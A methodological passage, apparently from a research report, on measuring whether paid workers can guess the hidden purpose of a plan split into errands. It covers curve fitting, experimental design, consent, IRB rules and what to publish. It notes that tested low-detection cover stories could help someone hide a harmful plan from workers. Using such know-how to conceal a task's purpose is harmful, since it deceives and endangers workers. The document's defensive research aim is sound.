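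The formula also has variants. At zero fragments, the example curve gives 6.5% instead of the 5% floor, because an S-shaped curve of this kind only approaches its floor. The *Weibull* version,

$$P(x) = g + (1-g-m)\left(1-e^{-(x/a)^b}\right),$$

starts exactly at $g$ when $x$ is zero. Its $a$ is the point at which the curve has covered 63% of the distance from floor to ceiling, so its values can't be compared with those from the first formula.

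Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give the general form behind both versions. They limit $m$ to 6% because people in a perception experiment should nearly always detect a strong signal, and more misses usually mean that something went wrong. That limit would be too low for the party, since a third of workers might never wonder what the cake is for. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* is a better precedent. Some of the children could barely do the task even with the largest pitch difference, so the researchers allowed $m$ up to about 60% and treated the ceiling as the best performance a listener could reach.

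The ceiling may also depend on how much workers gain from a correct answer. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) presents a theory in which people pay more attention when a correct answer earns them more. As the incentive rises across four levels, its estimates of the error rates at both ends of the curve fall from about 21% to 1% and the curve gets steeper, but the midpoint hardly moves. If the same happened with hidden purposes, a bonus for correct guesses would mainly change $m$ and $b$, and a study that compared only midpoints could miss the effect.

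The formula suits naming better than noticing because it treats $g$ as a fixed share of lucky or habitual answers. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* traces this idea to a rival of signal detection theory. For noticing, false alarms depend on how readily workers report a vague suspicion, so researchers can plot $d'$ against the number of fragments instead.

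### Fragments or bits

The dose, $x$, could be the number of fragments or the amount of evidence in them. A platform can count fragments, so the count is more useful for setting limits. But a microphone and a blank card then count as equal doses, even if the card reveals far more. The norming sample's ratings can instead measure each fragment in bits of evidence for the true purpose. If the curves for eight plans were far apart when plotted against fragments but close together against bits, the plans would differ mainly in how revealing their jobs are.

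Researchers can't add up the bits for each job, because the total can imply a share above 100%. If 5% of raters choose the party before reading anything, that share can rise at most twentyfold, which is 4.3 bits. Four jobs with 2 bits each would add up to 8 bits, a 256-fold rise that would bring the share to 1,280%.

One solution is to have raters judge whole sets of jobs. Another is to measure evidence by the change in odds, which has no upper limit. If the probability of a purpose rises from 5% to 50%, its odds against all other purposes rise from 1:19 to 1:1, a change of $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ bits. The bits from different clues add up if the clues are independent, but many won't be. The cake and the bunting both suggest a celebration, so whichever the worker sees second adds less than it would alone.

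Errors in the ratings also make the curve look too flat. Suppose the true doses have a standard deviation of 1 bit and about half of the raters choose the party. The fitted slope would then be roughly 9% too shallow with 20 raters per text, and about 2% too shallow with 100. The number of fragments has no such error, which is another reason to use it in the main analysis and bits in a supplementary one.

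### What the other factors could change

Specificity, the cover story and expertise could each move the midpoint, the slope or the ceiling. The table shows how changing only one of these curve parameters affects the example curve.

| Curve | 1 fragment | 2 fragments | 4 fragments | 8 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 15% | 47.5% | 88% |
| Midpoint of 6 instead of 4 | 6% | 7% | 15% | 80% |
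| Slope of 0.5 instead of 1 | 21% | 28% | 47.5% | 80% |
| Ceiling of 50% instead of 90% | 7% | 10% | 27.5% | 49% |

More specific instructions probably move the midpoint to the left, because each job reveals more, so workers need fewer jobs to recognise the plan. A convincing cover story could move it to the right, or it could lower the ceiling by persuading some workers that there is nothing to work out. The difference matters to a platform because workers who see enough of the plan will still recognise it if the midpoint moves, but showing them more won't help if the ceiling drops. The two possibilities differ most at eight fragments, where the rates are 80% and 49%, so researchers who stopped at four could easily confuse them.

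Expertise could affect all three. Caterers might need fewer clues to recognise the party, and more of them might eventually recognise it. If they also resemble one another more than other workers do, their curve will be steeper, because they will tend to recognise the party after about the same number of jobs.

Researchers can build these effects into the formula. For a worker $i$ on plan $j$, the midpoint could be

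$$a_{ij} = a_0 + a_S S_i + a_C C_i + a_E E_i + u_j,$$

where $S_i$, $C_i$ and $E_i$ describe the worker's instructions, cover story and expertise, and $u_j$ is how far plan $j$ differs from the average plan. If $a_C$ is 1.5, the cover story delays recognition by one and a half fragments. The slope and ceiling can have similar equations, but every extra term needs more data, so researchers should decide in advance which parameter they expect each factor to move.

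### Differences between workers and plans

A *multilevel model*, also called a hierarchical model, estimates both the average curve and the variation around it. It treats the $u_j$ for the eight plans as draws from a bell curve and estimates its width. Rouder, Morey and Pratte (2015) recommend such models for memory experiments, in which each combination of a person and an item gives a single yes-or-no answer, as in the party experiment.

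The model also moves uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose the estimate of the treasure hunt's midpoint from its own data is 2.5 fragments, with a standard error of 0.8, while midpoints across all the plans average 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The model gives the treasure hunt's own estimate a weight of $1/(1+0.8^2) = 0.61$, which moves the midpoint to about 3.1. This protects researchers from overinterpreting one unusual plan.

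When each worker answers only once, the model can't separate differences between workers from gradual learning within each worker. Suppose every worker recognises the party suddenly, after a number of jobs that varies between workers. If that number follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.8, the group curve is the same as the model's curve with a slope of 1, even though no individual's certainty rises gradually. The slope therefore describes only the group, and researchers need the sequential design, in which workers guess after every job, to draw conclusions about individuals.

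In that design, a worker who names the party after the third job will probably name it again after the fourth, so the 3,200 guesses from 400 workers aren't independent. Researchers can analyse one result per worker, the job (if any) after which that person settled on the party. A worker's tendency to repeat a guess can also distort the ceiling. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* warns that the influence of earlier trials can look like random error, and a worker who keeps guessing "a memorial" could similarly look like one who can't recognise a party.

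Courtin and colleagues found in simulations that multilevel models use data more efficiently than the usual method, which fits each person's curve and then compares the estimates. With a multilevel model, 20 people with 30 trials each were enough to detect a medium-sized difference in midpoints with 80% power, while the usual method needed 30 people. The gain would probably differ in tests of hidden purposes, where most workers answer once and the model mainly pools information across plans.

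### When the data can't determine the curve

Fixing the ceiling at 100% is simpler than estimating it, but it can make the fitted slope much too shallow. In an example by Wichmann and Hill, an observer who has answered 299 of 300 questions about a faint image blinks and gets the last one wrong. If the ceiling is fixed at 100%, that one answer cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the ceiling can vary, the slope is 1.062. In their simulations, a fixed ceiling made slopes up to 30% too shallow, and collecting more answers didn't reduce the error. They also concluded that 120 answers are too few for some choices of dose, even when the ceiling can vary.

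The more recent *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R* (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk but also shows that estimating both ends of the curve can make an effect harder to detect. It compares several kinds of model and notes that ordinary logistic regression can't estimate a floor or ceiling, even in its multilevel form. On simulated data with a few careless answers, the models without these parameters made the curve too shallow. On real data from nine people who judged speed by touch, fitting those models showed that vibration made the curve shallower. Fitting the multilevel model that estimated each person's floor and ceiling did not show this, because the margin of error was much wider. Balestrucci and colleagues consider a Bayesian multilevel model the most suitable kind when floors and ceilings matter, as they do here.

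A *Bayesian* model combines the data with a *prior*, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand. For the party, a prior might put $g$ mostly below 15% and allow $m$ anywhere from 0 to 80%. Researchers should repeat the analysis with different priors and with a simpler model. *Path integration from optic flow and the role of eye movements* similarly refitted its data with explicit error rates, and the differences between conditions stayed the same.

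Four numbers of fragments are just enough to estimate four parameters in principle, but they leave nothing over for testing whether the S-shape is right. They can also fail completely. The two curves in this table match to the nearest percentage point at every tested dose:

| Curve | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0.02$, $m = 0.10$, $a = 8$, $b = 0.6$ | 3% | 4% | 9% | 46% |
| $g = 0.03$, $m = 0.50$, $a = 5.8$, $b = 1.1$ | 3% | 4% | 9% | 46% |

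On the first curve, 90% of workers would eventually recognise the plan, but on the second only half would. No realistic sample size at these doses could distinguish the two curves, because the rates are still climbing at eight fragments. A similar problem occurs if nearly all of the rise falls between two neighbouring doses, since many different slopes then fit equally well.

*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide from the widely used Palamedes Toolbox, demonstrates the problem with 3,000 simulated answers at five signal strengths, none strong enough to bring performance close to the ceiling. Three curves with different ceilings fitted the answers about equally well because they differed noticeably only outside the tested range.

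The guide's main remedy is to add trials with a signal so strong that any miss must be a lapse. For the party, one group could do all eight jobs with the most detailed instructions and no cover story. Workers on the announced staff lunch can also help estimate the curve's floor, because any who write "surprise party" are guessing from habit. Adding groups with three and six fragments would show more of the curve's rise and leave two spare points to test its shape.

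The guide also recommends estimating one shared ceiling for all conditions, on the grounds that lapses don't depend on the signal. Researchers shouldn't do this across cover stories, since a good story might lower the ceiling. They also shouldn't estimate the ceiling directly from the group that saw the most fragments. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes that errors at the easiest tested level can occur because the range of levels was too narrow. Even on the original example curve, 11.5% of workers fail to guess the purpose after eight fragments, although only 10% would never guess it.

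A *monotone fit* avoids most of these assumptions and requires only that the detection rate never fall as workers do more jobs. Suppose groups of 100 workers who did 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 jobs name the party at rates of 8%, 14%, 12%, 45%, 43% and 86%. The fit averages neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order, which gives 8%, 13%, 13%, 44%, 44% and 86%. It doesn't estimate a slope, a ceiling or a rate for workers who did five jobs, but it does show a jump between three jobs and four.

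If the S-shaped curve passes close to these values, researchers can use it with more confidence. If it misses them by more than chance would explain, they should publish the monotone fit as the main result. They should also look at the raw rates, because the true curve could fall in places. For example, the old photographs might convince workers who had been thinking of a party that the errands are for a memorial.

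### How many workers a full design needs

A full *factorial design* tests every combination of the factors. With three levels of specificity, four numbers of fragments, three cover stories and two levels of expertise, there are

$$3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 72$$

combinations, or *cells*. At 30 workers per cell, the experiment needs 2,160 people, 1,080 of whom have to be experts. They would do 8,100 jobs between them. Giving every cell its own matched control would double all of these figures.

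With 30 workers in a cell, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of 18 points, which is too wide to tell researchers much about that cell. But researchers mostly compare factors, and every worker counts towards each comparison. With 720 workers on each cover story, the difference between two stories has a margin of about 5 points. The interaction between expertise and two of the cover stories uses four groups of 360 workers and has a margin of about 10 points.

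These margins hold only if a cover story has the same effect in every plan. If the effect varies between eight plans with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 5-point margin grows to almost 9. Doubling the number of workers would reduce it to about 8, and doubling the number of plans would reduce it to about 7.

A *fractional* design runs only some of the cells, chosen so that each pair of levels appears together equally often. Here that requires at least 72 cells, the smallest number that is a multiple of both nine (for two factors with three levels) and eight (for fragments and expertise together).

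Researchers who want a fractional design should therefore drop one level of specificity and one cover story. That leaves 32 cells, and a balanced half has 16, which requires 960 workers at 60 per cell. However, the usual half can't separate the interaction between specificity and cover story from part of the interaction between fragments and expertise. This makes the fractional design a poor choice when interactions are a main reason for the experiment, such as when researchers want to test whether added detail makes a cover story fail.

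A *staged* design is probably better for a first experiment:

| Stage | What varies | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the curve | Six numbers of fragments, 100 workers each | 600 |
| Test the job's wording | Three levels of specificity and three cover stories, at the two most informative numbers of fragments, 50 workers per cell | 900 |
| Test expertise | 200 experts and 200 others, at the same two numbers of fragments | 400 |

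This staged design needs 1,900 workers, only slightly fewer than the full design, but only 200 have to be experts. The first stage also shows whether the plan is worth testing further. If 90% of workers name the party after one job, researchers can write harder plans before they spend the rest of the money. However, the later stages don't test how specificity or the cover story matters at other doses. Workers may also change between stages, or talk to one another, so each later stage should repeat one group from the stage before.

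### Choosing doses as answers arrive

Adaptive methods choose each dose based on earlier answers. In the tasks used by Courtin and colleagues, software calculates after every answer which signal strength would most reduce the uncertainty about the person's midpoint and slope. If each worker gives only one answer, the software would have to choose the next worker's dose based on all previous workers' answers.

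The best doses depend on what researchers want to know. *ALINE* (2025) describes a machine-learning method for choosing them. When the aim was to estimate the floor and ceiling, the method picked easy signals at the extremes of the range, because mistakes on those signals mostly reflect guesses and lapses. A competing method that tried to estimate all four parameters at once did worse on the floor and ceiling, because the midpoint and slope dominated its choices. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) tests an adaptive method that targets only the midpoint and slope and assumes a floor of at most 15% and a lapse rate of at most 6%. For the party, the assumption about lapses could send most workers to the wrong doses.

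Two people have to score each guess before the software can use it, so adapting the doses in daily batches of about 100 workers would be more practical. But workers who join on Thursday would still get different doses from those who joined on Monday, so the effect of a forum post on Wednesday could be mistaken for an effect of dose. Assigning a fifth of each batch to doses at random would help researchers spot this. Adapting the doses also has limited benefit, because a plan with eight jobs has only eight possible doses.

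Measuring doses in bits allows many more possible doses, and it may help to spread workers across them. In simulations for *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation of motor-evoked potential recruitment curves* (2024), testing many levels of brain stimulation once each gave more accurate thresholds than testing fewer levels repeatedly. Those experiments measured the size of a muscle's response, which contains more information than a yes-or-no answer. Still, a hundred different sets of jobs with a few workers each might trace the curve better than four sets with hundreds of workers each.

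### Simulating the experiment first

*Power* is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. It depends heavily on the dose, as a rough calculation for the example curve shows. The table compares two groups of 100 workers at the usual 5% significance level:

| True effect of a cover story | 1 fragment | 4 fragments | 8 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint moves from 4 to 5 | 10% | 83% | 8% |
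| Ceiling drops from 90% to 75% | 5% | 19% | 77% |

An experiment with one fragment per worker would almost certainly miss a change in either the midpoint or the ceiling of the detection curve. Four fragments per worker are good for finding a change in the midpoint and eight for a change in the ceiling, so a study of cover stories needs to test both numbers of fragments.

Simple calculations like these leave out differences between plans, workers who quit, scoring errors and the difficulty of fitting the curve. Simulation can include them all. Researchers choose a plausible true curve, simulate workers' answers from it, analyse those answers exactly as they plan to analyse the real ones, and repeat this many times. The power is the share of repetitions in which the analysis finds the effect. Researchers should also simulate experiments with no effect, to check that the analysis finds one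 no more than 5% of the time.

Courtin and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of effect size, number of people and number of trials, and found that differences in slope generally take more data to detect than differences in midpoint. With 100 simulations, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of 8 percentage points, so 1,000 would be better for a final decision. Their multilevel models also failed to fit some of the simulated datasets properly, and simulating first makes it possible to find such problems before paying 2,000 people.

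The simulation should allow groups to differ by more than chance. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) gives a version of the curve in which each group's true rate varies around the predicted rate. If that variation has a standard deviation of 7 points at a rate of 50%, a group of 100 workers provides only about as much information as 34 independent workers. Variation this large could arise if one group worked on the afternoon when somebody posted about the party in a forum.

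### When almost nobody detects the plan

If none of 100 workers names the party, the true rate could still be about 3%. The reason is that with a true rate of $p$, the chance of no detections is $(1-p)^{100}$, and this falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

When no worker detects the purpose, the upper 95% confidence limit on the detection rate is roughly three divided by the number of workers, so no detections among 1,000 would put the limit at 0.3%. The real rate could be zero. The limit applies only to what workers write down, so if the open question misses a fifth of those who know, the limit for 100 workers rises to about 3.7%.

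A rate of 3% sounds negligible, but a plan may involve many workers. If each of 30 independent workers has a 3% chance of naming the purpose, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-0.03)^{30} \approx 60\%.$$

If none of 100 workers guesses the purpose, that result is compatible with anything from a 0% to a 60% chance that at least one person in a team of 30 would guess it. Researchers would need about 850 workers without a detection to lower the upper limit to 10%.

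Detection by one worker also stops a plan only if that worker acts. If one in ten of those who name the purpose reports it, the chance of at least one report falls from 60% to about 9%. False alarms add up across 30 workers just as correct guesses do, so a platform that investigated every plan with a single report might investigate many harmless ones, such as plans for staff lunches.

The 60% figure assumes that workers detect plans independently, but some plans are easier to detect than others. If half of all plans have a 6% detection rate and the other half have a rate of zero, the average is still 3%, but the chance that at least one of 30 workers detects a randomly chosen plan is only 42%. Workers may also rely on the same source. If all 30 asked the same chatbot what the job was for and got the same answer, they would provide little more protection than one worker. Workers who talk to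 each other also make less independent guesses, although they may be more likely to detect the plan if they combine what they know.

The workers in a real plan would also do different jobs, so researchers should multiply each worker's chance of missing the purpose instead of using an average. Those chances have to be measured with fragments like the ones the workers would see, so a rate from cake orders can't be applied to 30 workers who each do an untested job.

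Extending the curve beyond the tested doses is even riskier. The two curves matched at one, two, four and eight fragments, but for workers who do twelve jobs from a longer plan, one predicts that 83% would name the purpose and the other predicts 50%. The data don't favour either curve. Results from workers who do one job also can't be used to estimate how often people would recognise a plan from half a job, such as a request to look up the bakery's phone number.

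Toxicologists face this problem when they estimate how much of a chemical is safe to eat. They often calculate a *benchmark dose*, the dose at which the response exceeds the background rate by a set amount. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) usually sets that amount at 10% of those that would not have responded without the chemical. The original example curve has a 6.5% rate at zero fragments, so its benchmark dose is about 2.1 fragments. In its slides, EFSA (2023) advises choosing a rise within the range of observed responses and warns about datasets in which the benchmark dose would fall below the lowest dose tested.

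EFSA (2022) also measures the uncertainty of a benchmark dose by dividing its upper limit by its lower one. A platform setting a cap on how many jobs one account can give the same worker could use the same ratio. If the limits were 1.8 and 2.4 jobs, the ratio would be 1.3 and the cap would have a reasonable basis. If they were 0.5 and 6, the ratio would be 12, and the lower limit would be less than one job, where there are no test data.

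## Consent, deception and publication

Researchers normally tell people what a study is about before they agree to take part. But full disclosure would make it impossible to test whether workers guess a subtask's purpose, because a question like "can you tell that this cake is for a surprise party?" reveals the answer. Workers who don't know what researchers are measuring can't fully consent to it, though. Researchers have to choose how much to tell workers, and the choice can change the results.

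### Three ways to ask for consent

Under *general consent*, workers learn that they are in a study of paid jobs, what they will do, how long it takes and what it pays. They don't learn that researchers will ask what the jobs were for. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* gives a similar example, in which people take a quiz without knowing that the study is about background noise.

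Institutions disagree about whether withholding a purpose is deceptive. Aarhus University's *COBE No deception policy* (2020) allows researchers to state only the general purpose if they can assume that participants would still consent knowing the specific question. Under the University of Waterloo's *Deception including mild deception and more than mild deception*, partial disclosure may count as deception. Researchers could check the Aarhus assumption by describing the whole study to a separate group and asking whether they would have taken part. The Aarhus rule would presumably still exclude a false cover story. Workers could be shown the description "errands for the library" only if a library really needed the errands, so the researchers would have to hold the party that the errands were for.

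General consent probably affects the measurement least, but workers still know that they are in a study, and experienced participants may suspect a cover story.

*Authorised deception* means warning people beforehand that some information may be misleading, without saying which. Wendler (1996) proposed this as "second order consent" in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* argues that it is compatible with the spirit of informed consent, because people can decide whether they are willing to be misled.

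Warning workers about deception may, however, set them guessing. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises this worry about drug trials, where it could affect the results unpredictably. Martin and Katz tested authorised deception in a placebo experiment on pain and found no significant difference in recruitment, drop-out or pain relief. That is encouraging for placebo research, but they did not measure guesses.

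*Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests a more specific warning, in which researchers name the area where they may deceive participants, such as the effectiveness of a pill, and promise to be honest about everything else. In the party example, that area would be the reason for the job, so the warning would draw attention to the cover story. Researchers could instead promise that everything they say about pay, safety and privacy is true, and warn that other information may not be.

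In a *declared guessing game*, workers know from the start that the jobs belong to a plan and that they will have to identify it, so researchers don't need to mislead anyone. But like a bonus announced before the job, the game measures what workers can infer when they try. It can't measure whether they would notice the plan without being told there was one. It suits pilot studies and research on moderators.

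### Comparing the consent forms

Nobody seems to have compared these forms in a study of hidden purposes. A proposed experiment would randomly assign the form, with workers on both the party and the staff lunch for each one. The results might look like this invented example:

| Consent form | Name the party | Report another purpose, party plan | Report another purpose, lunch plan |
|---|---|---|---|
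| General consent | 12% | 30% | 15% |
| Authorised deception | 15% | 45% | 27% |
| Guessing game | 33% | Not asked | Not asked |

The warning raises reported suspicion by 15 points on the party plan and by 12 points on the lunch plan. Sensitivity ($d'$) is about 0.5 with either form, so the warning makes workers readier to report a suspicion but no better at telling the plans apart.

With 300 party workers on each form, the 21-point gap in naming between general consent and the game has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The 3-point gap between general consent and authorised deception has a margin of about 5.5 points, so the warning could have no effect or add 8 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 workers per form.

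Some people will decline after reading the warning, and they may be the most suspicious, so researchers should report how many decline each form. They should also ask workers at the end whether they remember the warning. If hardly anybody read it, it won't have affected the guesses, but workers won't have given meaningful consent either.

### When paid workers count as human subjects

In the United States, the *Common Rule*, set out in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), covers research with people that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. Some institutions agree to follow it more widely. A living person is a *human subject* if a researcher obtains information *about them*, for example by interacting with them, and then uses or analyses it. An *institutional review board* (IRB), a committee that protects participants, reviews such research.

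*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023; first released in 2022) distinguishes information *about* crowd workers from information that merely comes *from* them. Someone who labels parts of speech to train a language model supplies information about the text. Researchers often do this labelling themselves without being considered subjects of their own study, so Kaushik and colleagues count such workers as extra research staff. But when researchers randomly assign workers to conditions and analyse how they perform, the workers are clearly human subjects.

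Workers in a detection experiment are human subjects by this test, because their guesses are the data. People who score the guesses with a rubric are closer to research staff. The norming sample is harder to classify, because its ratings describe the texts but also show what people infer from them. It would be safest to treat those raters as participants too.

Some harmless research, including brief behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part, is exempt from most of the rule. Kaushik and colleagues stress that an IRB has to certify the exemption because researchers can't declare their own study exempt. If the study deceives people about its purpose, this exemption applies only if they agreed to take part knowing that they would be "unaware of or misled regarding" the purpose. It can therefore cover authorised deception, but not a false cover story used with only general consent.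 William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* applies the same condition when researchers only withhold the purpose.

Guidance from an advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2017) explains the exemption. In one example, which is close to the party experiment, diners agree to a survey after their meal without knowing that it concerns tipping policies, but they know that some aspects of the research will stay hidden until the end. That study qualifies for the exemption. A study with a simulated dating app on which every student gets rejected does not qualify, even with the same warning, because the rejection could humiliate people.

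The guidance also requires that any physical activity be minor and that the experimental procedure fit into a few hours on one day. An online experiment with job descriptions could qualify for the exemption, but a study that spreads eight errands over eight days couldn't. A study that used a tracking device to check where workers went would also lose the exemption, because the data have to come from workers' answers or from observation and recordings. Studies that don't qualify can still go ahead, but they need a fuller review.

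Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole in some institutions' review policies. If one team collected workers' guesses and released them anonymously without analysing what they show about the workers, and another team did that analysis, neither study would need review, although a single team doing both would. Kaushik and colleagues propose closing part of the loophole by adding the release of data to the rule's definition. A single team could still split its work into two studies without releasing anything, so they also suggest that IRBs look at related studies together. Researchers testing hidden purposes should submit the whole project for review, whoever analyses the data.

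### Professional and platform rules

Under Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. The APA is revising the code, and its *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session on the draft at the association's August 2026 convention.

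The condition about honest methods gives researchers another reason to compare consent forms. If authorised deception and general consent produced nearly the same detection curve, researchers would find it hard to justify deceiving workers without warning them.

Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* allows deception but adds its own requirements. Researchers have to restrict the study to people who have said they are comfortable with deceptive studies, and they can't reject anyone for an answer that the deception influenced. They also can't collect identifying information or pretend to. A party job that asked workers to upload an identity card to book the taxi would break this rule, even if the software deleted the upload.

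According to Prolific's *What are deception studies?*, participants who opt in can't tell beforehand which studies are deceptive. This helps the measurement because they agree to deception in general long before they see the subtask. But that agreement probably doesn't satisfy the US exemption by itself, since participants get no warning when they agree to a particular study. Relying on people who opt in also makes the sample less representative if people who dislike deception are better at spotting it.

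Other platforms may have different rules. Claw Earn bans practices intended to mislead, which could rule out any false cover story, so researchers should get written permission before posting anything there.

### Protecting workers on physical jobs

An errand exposes workers and the people they meet to risks that a web page doesn't. The protections for errands given here are proposals, although some follow from the rules above.

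Every act has to be legal and harmless whatever its purpose. Measuring a function room is fine, but asking when a real employee will be out invades that person's privacy, even if the plan is a party. The employee should be fictional or should have agreed to the question. Nobody else should take part without knowing it. A real bakery would lose money on a cake that nobody collects, which is another reason for a researcher to answer the phone. The staff who sign the card should know about the study.

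Workers should be able to stop at any point and keep their full pay. They shouldn't get a bad rating or lose later work for refusing, asking questions or reporting the job. Researchers should tell the platform about the study in advance so that a report doesn't count against the worker. They should also keep a phone line open during the errands, in case a worker feels unsafe or a passer-by calls the police.

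These protections make the results for acting less realistic. On a real marketplace, a worker who quits a $25 errand loses the $25, so refusals will probably be more common in the study. Researchers could avoid this by not mentioning the pay until somebody stops, but workers can't use a right they don't know about. Naming should change much less, because guaranteed pay doesn't make a party easier to guess.

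### Debriefing without spoiling the next session

Workers should get an explanation as soon as they have locked in their answer to the last of the fixed-order questions. It should cover the hidden purpose, the reason for concealing it and anything false they read. If many people don't guess the purpose, the explanation should mention this so that nobody feels foolish. Prolific requires researchers to debrief people who withdraw or run out of time as well.

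Letting workers withdraw their data can distort the results. If 30 of 100 workers name the party and 10 then withdraw, the rate among the remaining 90 could be anywhere from 22% to 33%, depending on who withdrew. Researchers should publish the number of withdrawals and this range, but not keep the withdrawn answers.

Workers who know the purpose can also tell people who haven't taken part yet. If 12% of workers would name the purpose without being told, but a tenth of later workers already know it, the measured rate among those later workers rises to about 21%. The psychologists' code would allow researchers to wait until data collection ends before explaining the purpose, but Prolific expects an explanation at the end of the study. It is better to finish all sessions within a day or two, explain promptly, and ask workers to keep the purpose to themselves until a stated date.

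Debriefing may also make workers distrust later requesters, even honest ones, because it reveals that they were deceived. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) reviewed psychological research and concluded that being deceived makes people suspicious. That suspicion is another reason to exclude previous participants from later rounds.

### What to publish

Other researchers can't check a detection curve without the job texts, the cover stories and the scoring rules. Simonsohn found the odd scenario about a man who cut himself because he could examine the results for each pair. Open materials would let others look for similar problems in the party experiment, and platforms could use open results to protect workers.

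The same results could help someone exploit workers. A table of the cover stories and job combinations with the lowest detection rates would also show how to keep workers from finding out what they are doing. Anyone can work out that vague instructions and a believable reason make a job's purpose harder to guess, but tested wordings and exact rates would save someone who wanted to exploit workers some trial and error. Results from harmless plans may not carry over to harmful ones, though.

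Under the Common Rule, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks it reviews. Researchers deciding whether to publish findings that could be misused would therefore need a separate opinion, for instance from someone who investigates abuse on a job marketplace.

| Choice | What other researchers could do | What someone exploiting workers could learn |
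|---|---|---|
| Full release | Repeat the experiment and reanalyse every anonymous answer | Detection rates for every wording and combination of jobs |
| Harmless materials with aggregate curves | Repeat the experiment and check the results for each plan | The general shape of the curves, or more by rerunning the experiment |
| Access on request | Whatever the people who hold the data approve | Little, unless they get approval under false pretences |

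Full release makes sense for the guessing game and for experiments that vary only the number of fragments. For cover stories, a better default is to publish the harmless materials (the party and lunch texts, the questions and the rubric) and a curve for each plan, with results averaged over cover stories that have similar fit ratings. Readers could then see that poor fit raises suspicion without getting a ranking of the most effective lies. However, nobody outside the team could check whether one strange cover story caused the whole effect.

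Researchers can share data withheld from publication on request, but this works badly if they decide who gets access, because they may be slow or may turn away critics. An independent archive could instead apply written criteria and require users not to identify workers or pass on the data. Workers' written guesses about the subtask's purpose need checking before anyone shares them, since a worker might include an identifying detail, such as having once worked at a particular library.

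Researchers should choose among these options before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to withhold an embarrassing curve and claim they did so for safety. If almost no workers detect the plan under some condition, researchers should tell the platforms first and give them a fixed period to add safeguards before the paper is published.
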